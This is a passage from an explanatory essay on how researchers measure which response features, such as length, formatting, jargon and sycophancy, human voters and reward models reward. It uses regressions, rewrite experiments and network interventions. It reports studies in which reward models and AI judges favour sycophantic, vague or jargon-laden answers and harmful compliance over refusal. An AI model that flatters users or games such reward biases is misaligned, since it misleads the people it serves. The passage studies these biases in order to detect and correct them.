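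Another experiment by Singhal and colleagues suggests that the features that accompany length matter. They dropped the reward model and trained the policy only to approach a target length. On WebGPT, language models standing in for human annotators preferred this policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a win rate of only 48%, even though these answers were longer, averaging 141 tokens against the length-trained policy's 118. The stand-in annotators must have been responding to something other than length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target by writing more descriptive answers.

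They also retrained the reward models on balanced data, in which the preferred answer was the shorter one as often as the longer one. The correlation between length and score fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. Length alone could no longer predict the preferred answer in the balanced RLCD data, so that model may have learned to reward features that correlate with length.

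### Sycophancy among 23 features

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether human choices encourage sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used logistic regression to predict the human choice from all 23 features at once.

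The regression was Bayesian, with a prior that favoured coefficients close to zero. Under this prior, the most probable set of coefficients is the one the lasso would give. Sharma and colleagues chose the strength of the prior by testing predictions on held-out comparisons. As the simulations of selection on correlated traits showed, this kind of tuning helps prediction more than it helps identify which individual features matter.

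The regression picked the preferred response 71.3% of the time, nearly matching the roughly 72% of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature had a large effect. If two responses differed in only one feature, the regression gave the favoured one at most about a 56% chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, and truthful responses were also favoured.

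The result for beliefs combines two features, matching what the user stated and matching what the user implied. The estimated coefficients for these features had a correlation of −0.3, the strongest of any pair, so the data determine their sum better than either one separately. Adding them is reasonable, but it gives the combined feature an advantage in a ranking where every other entry is a single coefficient. When Sharma and colleagues varied the analysis, matching the user's beliefs was always one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

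A single coefficient also averages over users who are right and users who are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines HH-RLHF, along with two other datasets, using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing was appropriate. This weakens the claim that human preference data generally teaches flattery, though data on some kinds of question may still do so.

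### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks them to vote. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four style features to the Bradley–Terry regression that ranks the chatbots:

P(A beats B) = σ(a_A − a_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

Each a is a chatbot's strength, each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each c is that feature's coefficient. The features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages in Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for formatting. To get z, LMSYS divided the difference between the answers by their sum and then normalised it. By this measure, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ much more in length than answers of 500 and 520.

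| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

When a regression includes both length and Markdown features, the coefficient for length falls only slightly, while the coefficient for lists falls by 72%. Much of the apparent preference for lists arose because answers with lists tend to be longer. With a coefficient of 0.249, each unit of normalised length raises an answer's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 56%. The list coefficient of 0.031 corresponds to a rise to 50.8%.

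Including each chatbot's strength in the regression helps because better models may also write longer answers. The strength terms account for any stable difference between chatbots, so the style coefficients depend on variation from one battle to the next. But the strength terms do not account for the quality of individual answers. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct.

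The correction changed the ranking considerably, and the changes depended on which features it included:

| Chatbot | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the regression. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, close to the earlier value, and no other coefficient exceeded 0.05 in absolute value. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.042 when the regression left out length and Markdown, and 0.029 when it included them. Emoji count had a coefficient of almost exactly zero.

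Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which estimates coefficients for the same four features from its own votes. In May 2026, the leaderboard, now called Arena, added corrections for a tendency to favour the answer on the left and for an advantage to chatbots from the same company as the chatbot that wrote earlier parts of the conversation (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*). These corrections are easier to justify than the one for length because appearing on the left does not make an answer better. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that takes into account factual accuracy, which the style features do not measure.

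### When a control removes quality

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Longer answers did well here too. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with some ties. More surprisingly, slower answers also did better, even after controlling for length and Markdown.

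People probably don't enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, or that the regression omits some feature correlated with delay. If spending longer on an answer makes it better, controlling for loading time removes part of what users were voting for. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering dropped from second place to seventh with loading time as the only control, but only to third with all three controls.

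*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines the same problem with formatting in Compar:IA, a French arena. Even after style control, chatbots with higher ratings used more formatting (a correlation of 0.46). The amount by which style control changed a chatbot's rating correlated at −0.98 with its average amount of formatting. Style control therefore lowers the ratings of chatbots that format heavily almost mechanically, whether their formatting merely sways voters or is part of a better answer.

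### Features that nobody chose in advance

All these studies began with a list of features that researchers thought might matter. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead developed a method that finds the features in the data. They applied it to seven preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, votes from LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena) and upvotes from Reddit.

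An embedding model first turned each response in a pair into a list of numbers representing its content. A sparse autoencoder then learned to reconstruct the difference between the two lists from 32 features, only about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive if the first response has more of it and negative if the second does.

These features have no names at first, so Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature was strongly active and describe how the two responses differed. A smaller language model then used the description to label 300 other pairs. The researchers kept the feature only if these labels had a statistically significant correlation with its actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed, compared with only about five when the researchers used principal components instead of an autoencoder.

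Finally, they fitted a separate logistic regression for each feature to predict the annotator's choice from that feature and the difference in word count. They report the difference in win rate between pairs where the first response has more of the feature and pairs where the second does, with the difference in length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
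|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Gives actionable steps instead of mindset advice | +17 | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
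| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

The method found features that a researcher might not have thought to test. Three of the five strongest features in the LMArena data concerned potentially unsafe content. Voters mostly chose answers that complied with harmful requests over refusals.

The features also predict choices fairly well. Movva and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher value to a comparison the first response won than to one it lost. Random guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, a regression on all the features scored 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons scored 0.766. The regression came close to the reward model on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) but did much worse on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789).

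The HH-RLHF result is odd, since Sharma and colleagues nearly matched a reward model on part of that dataset with 23 features. The measures and samples differ, but one likely reason is that the autoencoder takes only the responses as input, and the prompt is needed to tell whether a response matches the user's beliefs. Movva and colleagues found that letting response embeddings interact with the prompt raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, a larger gain than on most datasets.

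The feature names need to be read with some caution. Across all 32 features, the average correlation between a feature's values and the labels based on its description was only 0.33. The features that passed the check presumably did better, but the −31 points figure is for a pattern in the embeddings that "refuses the request" describes only approximately. Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices in writing, provides independent evidence that the descriptions are meaningful. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive ones picked at random.

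### One feature at a time

Each figure in the table comes from a regression that controls only for length, so it may also reflect the effects of other features. For example, refusals probably contain few headings or lists, so the coefficient for refusing may include some of the penalty for plain formatting. For the same reason, a reader cannot add the effects of two features to predict how a response with both would do.

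Movva and colleagues checked some of this overlap. For each of five datasets, they entered the ten strongest features into one regression, along with length. Of the 50 features, 43 remained statistically significant. The number fell to 34 when they added ten features per dataset from Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that asks a language model to propose the principles behind people's choices. Most of the features therefore carry some information that the others do not. But a coefficient can shrink considerably and remain significant, so these counts do not show that the published changes in win rate are right.

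In the sustainability result, the annotators were probably rejecting answers that missed the point of the question, rather than environmentalism itself, as the name suggests. In one example, a person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer began by recommending rented or second-hand clothes for the sake of the planet. A dislike of environmentalism also seems less likely because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, including in answers to people who ask about it.

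Movva and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "we cannot be sure if these features causally affect human preference". They add that a model can learn a feature from the data whether or not it is causal. So the coefficients are still useful to developers, who can look for patterns that a reward model might learn and change the data before training.

They tried this with refusals. In the 1,000 LMArena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses, then trained a small reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the original votes had trained the model to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other questions did not change significantly.

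The swap is stronger evidence than a coefficient because the researchers changed something and observed the effect. It shows that those comparisons affect how a reward model treats harmful requests. But the swap reversed every difference between the two responses, including tone and formatting, so it does not isolate refusal as the feature the model learned.

### Other ways to find features automatically

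Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, look for features without using preferences. A language model proposes yes-or-no descriptions of the texts, and the method keeps those that best help another model reconstruct the texts. Preference models based on these features did at least as well as those based on features written by experts. Because the selection ignores preferences, it cannot favour features that happen to predict them in one sample. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* uses a method closer to that of Movva and colleagues, but predicts the choices of a language-model judge.

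A reward model can also have the weights built in. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, attached a sparse autoencoder to the middle layer of a language model and made the score a weighted sum of its features:

R = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

These weights are exact direct effects of the internal features rather than estimates, so collinearity and sampling error are no longer a problem. However, they do not give the effect of an edit to the text. One feature, which GPT-4o described as calculations and programming, has a weight of +0.0008, but adding a worked calculation to an answer would change many of the tens of thousands of features at once. The feature names also still come from a language model.

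### Features that do not vary and features that earn nothing

A feature may be missing from a list of results because people don't care about it, or because the dataset can't show whether they do. Movva and colleagues use "measurable preferences" for features that differ between the two responses in a pair, and "expressed preferences" for those that also predict which response annotators choose. If the two responses in each pair always express the same values, whether secular or traditional, no number of votes can show which values the annotators prefer.

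What a dataset can measure depends on how its creators produced the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's 21 language models differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, so its responses differed more in content and had a fairly consistent style. A weak result for tone in Community Alignment would therefore be weaker evidence that annotators care little about tone than the same result in PRISM.

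A simple calculation shows how much variation a study needs. Suppose a feature has no effect and m comparisons contain one response with it and one without. The share of these that the response with the feature wins will be about 50%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly

98/√m percentage points

In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a feature that differs in half of them has a margin of error of 1.4 points, so a result near 50% rules out all but very small effects. The margin is 4.4 points if the feature differs in 5% of comparisons, and 31 points if it differs in only ten, which makes the result almost uninformative. These margins widen when the feature is correlated with length or other features in the regression. When Movva and colleagues compared the same features across five datasets, using 10,000 comparisons from each, they sensibly left out any feature that occurred in less than 5%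 of a dataset.

A coefficient near zero can also hide disagreement, as in the earlier case of headings that half the annotators like and half dislike. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much a coefficient varies from person to person. Responses in this dataset differ in whether they discuss food, but almost no annotators seem to care, since the average coefficient is 0.02 and the standard deviation across annotators is only 0.07. Writing in paragraphs instead of lists has an average coefficient of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, and the model estimates that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

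### What the studies agree on

People tend to choose longer and more structured answers in Chatbot Arena, in Scale AI's arena and across the datasets that Movva and colleagues compared, where direct answers also did well. Length had by far the largest coefficient of the style features in both of Chatbot Arena's joint regressions. Preferences for other features differ much more between datasets. For example, flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets may learn a compromise that suits none of them.

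None of these regressions has a reliable measure of whether each answer is correct. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge truthfulness, Arena's style regressions included no measure of it, and Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The coefficients for length and formatting may therefore include some of the reward for correctness.

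Most of these regressions also predict human votes, which do not determine what a reward model will learn. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) has a better design for this purpose, because it fits similar regressions on citations and length separately to human votes and to the choices of language-model judges and a Skywork reward model. However, it has only 169 observations in one of its two datasets. Even a large study of this kind would compare answers that already differ in many ways, so it could not show whether adding a list to a particular answer would change the outcome.

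## Changing one feature and scoring the response again

Male long-tailed widowbirds in the Kenyan highlands grow tails about half a metre long. A regression could not rule out that good condition causes both long tails and more mates. In *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, Andersson (1982) altered the tails instead.

Andersson sorted 36 males into nine groups of four with similar tails and territories, and randomly assigned the treatments within each group. He cut one male's tail to about 14 cm and glued the removed feathers to a second male's tail, making it 20 to 30 cm longer. He left the third male's tail as it was. He cut the fourth male's tail and glued it back together at its original length.

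Females nest in a male's territory, so Andersson measured mating success by the number of active nests there. According to Stanford's *Sexual Selection*, the males did not differ significantly before the treatment. Afterwards, males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and males with shortened tails the fewest. The males with shortened tails held their territories as long as the others, so competition between males did not seem to explain the long tails.

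Andersson assigned long tails to males at random, so he did not need to measure the males' condition or even know that it mattered. A regression can't rule out confounders that nobody measured, however many controls it includes.

Andersson told Sridhar (2017, *Revisiting Andersson 1982*) that he had first planned to use only untouched males as controls. He added the males with repaired tails because he worried that cutting and gluing might itself have an effect. A male with a repaired tail has been through the same operation as a male with a lengthened one, so comparing them isolates the effect of length. Editing text might also have effects beyond the intended change, and a similar control works there.

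### Rewriting a response twice

A researcher can ask a language model to make a response longer "but change nothing else", then score both versions. The language model will usually change other things too, such as fixing typos or tidying the formatting. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, that accounts for these unintended edits. It estimates the average change in score when a feature is added and everything else about the response stays the same.

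Reber and colleagues compare three estimators. The naive one subtracts the mean score of responses without the feature from the mean score of responses with it. It compares existing responses, so it has the same problem as a selection differential.

The other two use rewrites. For a response y that has the feature, let y⁰ be a rewrite without it, and let y⁰¹ be a rewrite of y⁰ that puts the feature back. The estimates are

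single rewrite: R(y) − R(y⁰)

double rewrite: R(y⁰¹) − R(y⁰)

For a response that lacks the feature, the language model first adds it and then removes it. The score of the version without the feature is still subtracted from the score of the version with it. RATE is the average of these differences. The original response is not part of the comparison, just as Andersson could compare birds with lengthened tails to birds with repaired ones without using the untouched birds.

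A made-up case shows the difference. Suppose a feature adds 0.2 to the score, typos subtract 2.0, and the rewriter fixes every typo it sees. Half of the responses have the feature, and 30% of those contain typos. The responses without the feature contain none.

| Estimator | Responses with the feature | Responses without it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | – | – | 0.2 − 0.3 × 2.0 = −0.4 |
| Single rewrite | 0.2 − 0.3 × 2.0 = −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
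| Double rewrite | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The single rewrite goes wrong because it removes the typos along with the feature. The double rewrite compares two versions without typos.

### Why the unintended edits cancel

To prove that this works, Reber and colleagues divide a response's features into the target W, the features Z that the rewriter never alters, and the features E that it may alter by accident. They then make two assumptions. One is that the accidental features of a rewritten text follow the same distribution whether the rewriter was adding the target feature or removing it. The other is that the reward is additive, so that accidental features contribute the same amount whatever the values of W and Z:

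R = f(W, Z) + h(E)

Let E′ be the accidental features after one rewrite and E″ those after two. For a response with the target feature, the two estimates are then

single rewrite: f(1, Z) − f(0, Z) + h(E) − h(E′)

double rewrite: f(1, Z) − f(0, Z) + h(E″) − h(E′)

The single rewrite and the double rewrite both give the correct answer, f(1, Z) − f(0, Z), plus an error. In the double rewrite, E′ and E″ come from the same distribution, so the error averages to zero over many responses. In the single rewrite, E comes from the original text, which may be full of typos, and averaging over more responses does not remove the error.

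RATE also gives separate averages for responses that originally had the feature and those that did not. The two averages can differ for good reason. For example, deleting the headings from a tutorial may matter more than adding headings to a two-line answer.

### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested the estimators in cases where they knew roughly what the effect should be. They took IMDB film reviews, added typos only to those that began with a vowel, and scored them all with the reward model FsfairX. Starting with a vowel should make almost no difference to the score, but the naive and single-rewrite estimates of its effect became more negative as the number of typos grew, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

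One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant instead of a vowel, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. The estimated effect of the vowel is therefore −2.0 with a single rewrite, which compares the original with the first rewrite, and 0 with a double rewrite, which compares the two rewrites.

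In another test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that judges whether a review is positive. A review's length should hardly affect that judgement. They built datasets of about 9,000 reviews each, in which length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate of length's effect grew with the correlation. The RATE estimate stayed close to zero throughout, and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below it.

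In the last of these datasets, every positive review is long and every negative review is short, so regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of sentiment. Rewriting the reviews makes this possible by producing the missing short positive and long negative ones.

### How much length bias remains

On public reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also looked at a model from NCSOFT, which had tried to remove several of FsfairX's biases, including length bias. According to RATE, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may penalise complexity instead.

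Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples for length, from a dataset of answers to everyday questions. The reward model ArmoRM scored most of them around 0.1. One answer about video games, written largely in lower case, scored 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and shortening that rewrite lowered the score only to 0.147. Removing the extra length therefore left about four-fifths of the gain, which probably came from tidier writing.

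On average across the eight examples, the longer version scores 0.019 higher than the shorter one when one of the two is the original, but only 0.002 higher when both are rewrites. Eight examples are far too few to measure ArmoRM's response to length, but they illustrate how a preference for polished text can look like a preference for long text.

These results do not contradict those of Singhal and colleagues, who studied older reward models and did not edit answers to test the effect of length. But their correlations are now even weaker evidence that length itself earned the reward.

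### When the errors do not cancel

Some unintended edits happen only when the rewrite goes in one direction. In one of Reber and colleagues' sentiment examples, a response lists what a degree in criminal justice enables people to do. The rewriter made it negative by listing what the degree leaves people unable to do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Making the response positive again raised the score to 0.109. RATE would record an effect of 0.070 for positive sentiment, but the negative version is also false. A second rewrite cannot correct for this, because the text is false only when it is negative.

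Length has a similar problem, because when the rewriter shortens an answer and then lengthens it again, it may not restore the lost information. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the instruction partly defines the feature. For example, telling the rewriter to make an answer "more helpful" defines a different feature from telling it to also add relevant information. The length estimate therefore measures the effect of the changes GPT-4o makes when asked for a longer answer.

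Errors can also build up. Suppose each pass through the rewriter loses some detail and lowers the score by 0.05 points. The double rewrite compares a text rewritten twice with one rewritten once. If the response started with the feature, the twice-rewritten text has it, so the estimate of the feature's effect is 0.05 too low. If the response started without the feature, the once-rewritten text has it, so the estimate is 0.05 too high. These errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are the same size, but the average for each group is still wrong.

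The additivity assumption fails if a feature matters more in tidy text. If headings add 0.5 to a tidy answer's score and nothing to a sloppy answer's, RATE will report 0.5 even for a dataset of sloppy answers, because the rewriter tidies them all first.

Finally, some responses do not have the feature in any meaningful sense. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to change its sentiment, it produced phrases such as "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instructions. They had to do this themselves after GPT-4o kept answering questions it was supposed to rewrite.

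### Asking people about the same edits

Scoring an edited response shows how the reward model reacts, but not whether people would agree. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected both human and model judgements. They used RATE's double rewrites to produce pairs that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data scored the same pairs, and three commercial language models also acted as judges.

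They report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human judges' majority choice.

The reward models preferred the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time. People also liked lists, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these pairs, so the preference is not a fault by itself. The models chose versions with more jargon or vaguer claims far more often than people did, and disagreed with people on more than half of those pairs. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across all five features.

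Across the edited pairs, having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward model tended to score responses higher when these features stood out, although people slightly disliked them.

With 100 pairs, the margin of error on a skew is up to about 10 points, so the 60.1% preference for longer versions is barely distinguishable from indifference. Miscalibration is hard to interpret when people are divided. If people and a model each choose the sycophantic version half the time, and their choices are unrelated, they will disagree on 50% of pairs even though neither favours sycophancy. The reward models' miscalibration on sycophancy was 40.6%, yet their skew was similar to people's. The commercial judges are more concerning here because they preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about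 50% for people.

The edits also sometimes changed more than one feature. In the example of added length, a sentence about the benefits of exercise is expanded to mention aerobic exercise, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, which adds jargon and specific detail as well as words.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one response had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models may have amplified this small advantage for jargon. But the original comparisons did not isolate jargon, so annotators may have chosen those answers for their expertise. When the edits separated jargon from expertise, people no longer favoured it, while the reward models still did. (Bharadwaj and colleagues went on to retrain the models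 on edited pairs.)

### Proposing features and testing them

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose features by comparing two responses to the same prompt, one of which the reward model scored higher. Each proposal is a short description, such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process".

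A second language model then makes two edits to test the proposal. It adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower the score. He and colleagues counted a proposal as fully successful only if both scores changed as predicted. They used the successful and unsuccessful proposals to train the explainer further, so that it learned to suggest features that pass the test.

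These are the results for FsfairX on 300 new pairs of responses, with three proposals per pair:

| Source of the proposed features | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Explainer before training on edits | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Explainer after training on edits | 65% | 59% | 48% |

The explainer in the last two rows is a four-billion-parameter model. Training on edits made it clearly better than GPT-4o, but more than half of its proposals still failed at least one of the tests. Nearly two-thirds of GPT-4o's proposals failed, although they presumably sounded reasonable. This is a good reason to distrust an untested explanation of a score, even one written by a capable model.

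In one successful test, two responses gave wrong answers to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, for which the correct answer is v = −1. One gave v = 4 with no working and scored 2.4, while the other reached v = 24 in steps and scored 4.8. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the first response raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the second lowered its score by 3.6. For this prompt, the reward model's score rose with the appearance of working, even when the answer was wrong.

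Requiring both tests gives some protection against side effects. Suppose the feature is worth e points and every edit also changes the score by c points, perhaps by improving the grammar. Adding the feature changes the score by e + c, and removing it changes the score by −e + c. Both tests succeed only if e is larger than the size of c. If the side effect is the same in both edits, it cancels when one change is subtracted from the other, and half the difference is e.

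Almost any edit to an unusually good answer is likely to make it a little worse, and almost any edit to a very bad one may improve it. A feature with no effect could therefore pass both tests, lowering the score when removed from a good answer and raising it when added to a bad one. In one example, the better of two answers about waves ended by inviting the user to say what kind of wave they meant. The editor added this invitation to the worse answer in place of an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, and the score rose by 2.5 points. Removing the invitation from the better answer lowered the score by only 0.3 points, so much of the 2.5 may have come from deleting the irrelevant question. He and colleagues compare edited responses with the originals, so a second rewrite would be a useful addition. It would also help to count how often random edits of similar size pass both tests.

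He and colleagues also used the method to look for biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs of responses, they identified six suspicious patterns, including restating the user's situation, mentioning related topics nobody asked about, and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. These patterns are more specific than "length" and easier to edit. The search was not completely open-ended, though, because the explainer's training data included the pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues and another dataset about reward hacking.

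### Changing the network instead of the text

Researchers can also intervene inside the reward model. A typical reward model computes its score in the last step as

R = w · h + b

where h is a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, w is a fixed list of weights, and b is a constant. Each layer of the network adds its output to a running total, and h is the final total. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution from each component, plus a contribution from the input. Researchers call this attribution. It is cheap, since one pass through the network gives every contribution.

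Activation patching is slower but intervenes on the network. The researcher runs the network on the preferred response, replaces one component's output with its output for the rejected response, and recomputes the score through the later layers. The change in the score shows how much it depended on that component.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared attribution with patching on a Skywork reward model with 64 components. For one pair of responses from a helpfulness test, the sizes of the attributions and patching effects had a rank correlation of −0.445, so components that seemed important by one method tended to seem unimportant by the other. The three largest attributions were in the last three layers (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points), while the three largest patching effects were in the first two (30.3, 11.5 and 6.1 points).

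That correlation was the most extreme of six, each from a single pair of responses:

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

The six pairs suggest that attribution poorly predicts what happens when a component changes, though they do not establish that the correlation is usually negative.

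For example, suppose an early component of a simple network detects headings and records the result in a form that the final weights ignore. A late component reads this record and adds 2 points to the score. Attribution gives 2 to the late component and 0 to the early one, but disabling the early component would remove both points. Attribution therefore resembles a direct effect, while patching resembles a total effect. If a spare component takes over whenever the late one fails, the late component still has an attribution of 2, but disabling it doesn't change the score.

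Patching can also give misleading results. Preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness test differed by 6.4 points on average, so a patch that changes the score by 30 points has probably combined signals from the two texts in a way that no real text would, rather than made the preferred response look like the rejected one. Nadaf's software flags patches whose results lie far from normal activity.

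Interventions on concepts inside the network need similar care. Nadaf found directions in Skywork's internal activity for six concepts, including agreement, confidence and hedging, and added each direction in varying amounts. All six raised the score. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so the directions may share something more general. The increases were also almost exactly proportional to how well each direction lined up with w, so the intervention added little to what the weights already showed. When Nadaf tested whole responses instead, Skywork gave confident and sycophantic versions lower scores, although there were only two pairs for each feature.

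Editing the text is a more direct way than internal methods to test whether a reward model rewards headings. Once edits have shown that headings affect the score, internal methods are more useful for finding out how the model detects them.

### What an edit measures and what β measures

Editing a response and scoring it again measures how much that response's score changes, including the effects of anything else the edit altered, whereas a selection gradient compares existing responses. Editing doesn't require a list of other features, because the unedited parts of the response stay the same even if nobody has measured them.

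In the three-feature example, length had a weight of 0 and headings had a weight of 0.5. Suppose a language model lengthens each answer by one unit and also adds 0.6 units of headings. The score rises by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. This rise is the total effect of lengthening the answers, so it doesn't contradict the regression coefficient of 0, which is the direct effect of length.

The effect of an edit can also differ from the regression coefficient β because edits are often large. Suppose the reward is R = 2z − z², where z is response length, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then β is 2. Lengthening every response by one standard deviation raises the mean score from −1 to 0, a gain of only 1, because many responses pass the length at which the reward peaks (z = 1). Lengthening them by a tenth of a standard deviation gives a gain of 0.19, or 1.9 per unit, which is close to β. Researchers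 who compare an edit with β should therefore keep the edit small or try several sizes.

### Text the policy would not write

Females preferred Andersson's longest tails, which were longer than those of wild males. This shows that their preference extends beyond the natural range of tail lengths, but not how strongly it acts within that range. Andersson told Sridhar that nobody had studied natural variation in tail length and mating success in this species. Biologists have studied it in the related red-collared widowbird, using a selection analysis in which tail length was the only measured trait that clearly affected a male's nesting success.

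Edited responses can be just as unnatural. In RATE, GPT-4o writes both texts in each comparison, so the result describes how the reward model treats GPT-4o's prose. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly warn that their edits may not cover the ways these features occur naturally. If the policy being trained writes differently, the effect on its responses may be larger or smaller.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. To find out what the reward model currently rewards in the policy's answers, a researcher should edit samples of those answers and check that the edited versions still resemble the policy's output. The policy can also do the rewriting, which keeps the style closer to its own.

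Unusual edits are useful for finding weaknesses that training might exploit, but it still matters how often the starting policy writes the kind of text they produce. Suppose it writes a certain kind of padded answer a million times less often than ordinary answers. In the ideal solution for training with a KL penalty of weight τ, padded answers become equally common only if they score τ × ln(1,000,000), or 13.8τ, higher. That is 0.55 points at τ = 0.04 and 1.66 points at τ = 0.12. An edit that gains 0.1 points by producing such text is therefore a minor concern, while one that gains 2 points is serious.

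### Using edits and regression together

Regression can examine dozens of features at once and costs almost nothing once the labels exist. Edits need a separate set of rewrites for each feature, though these have become cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. It makes sense to choose candidates with regression, or with an explainer like that of He and colleagues, and then test the important ones with edits. The candidates should include features with small coefficients and large standard errors, because overlap with other features can hide a real effect.

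The researcher can then measure all the features again in the edited text and use the regression to predict how much the score should have changed:

predicted change = β₁ × (change in feature 1) + β₂ × (change in feature 2) + …

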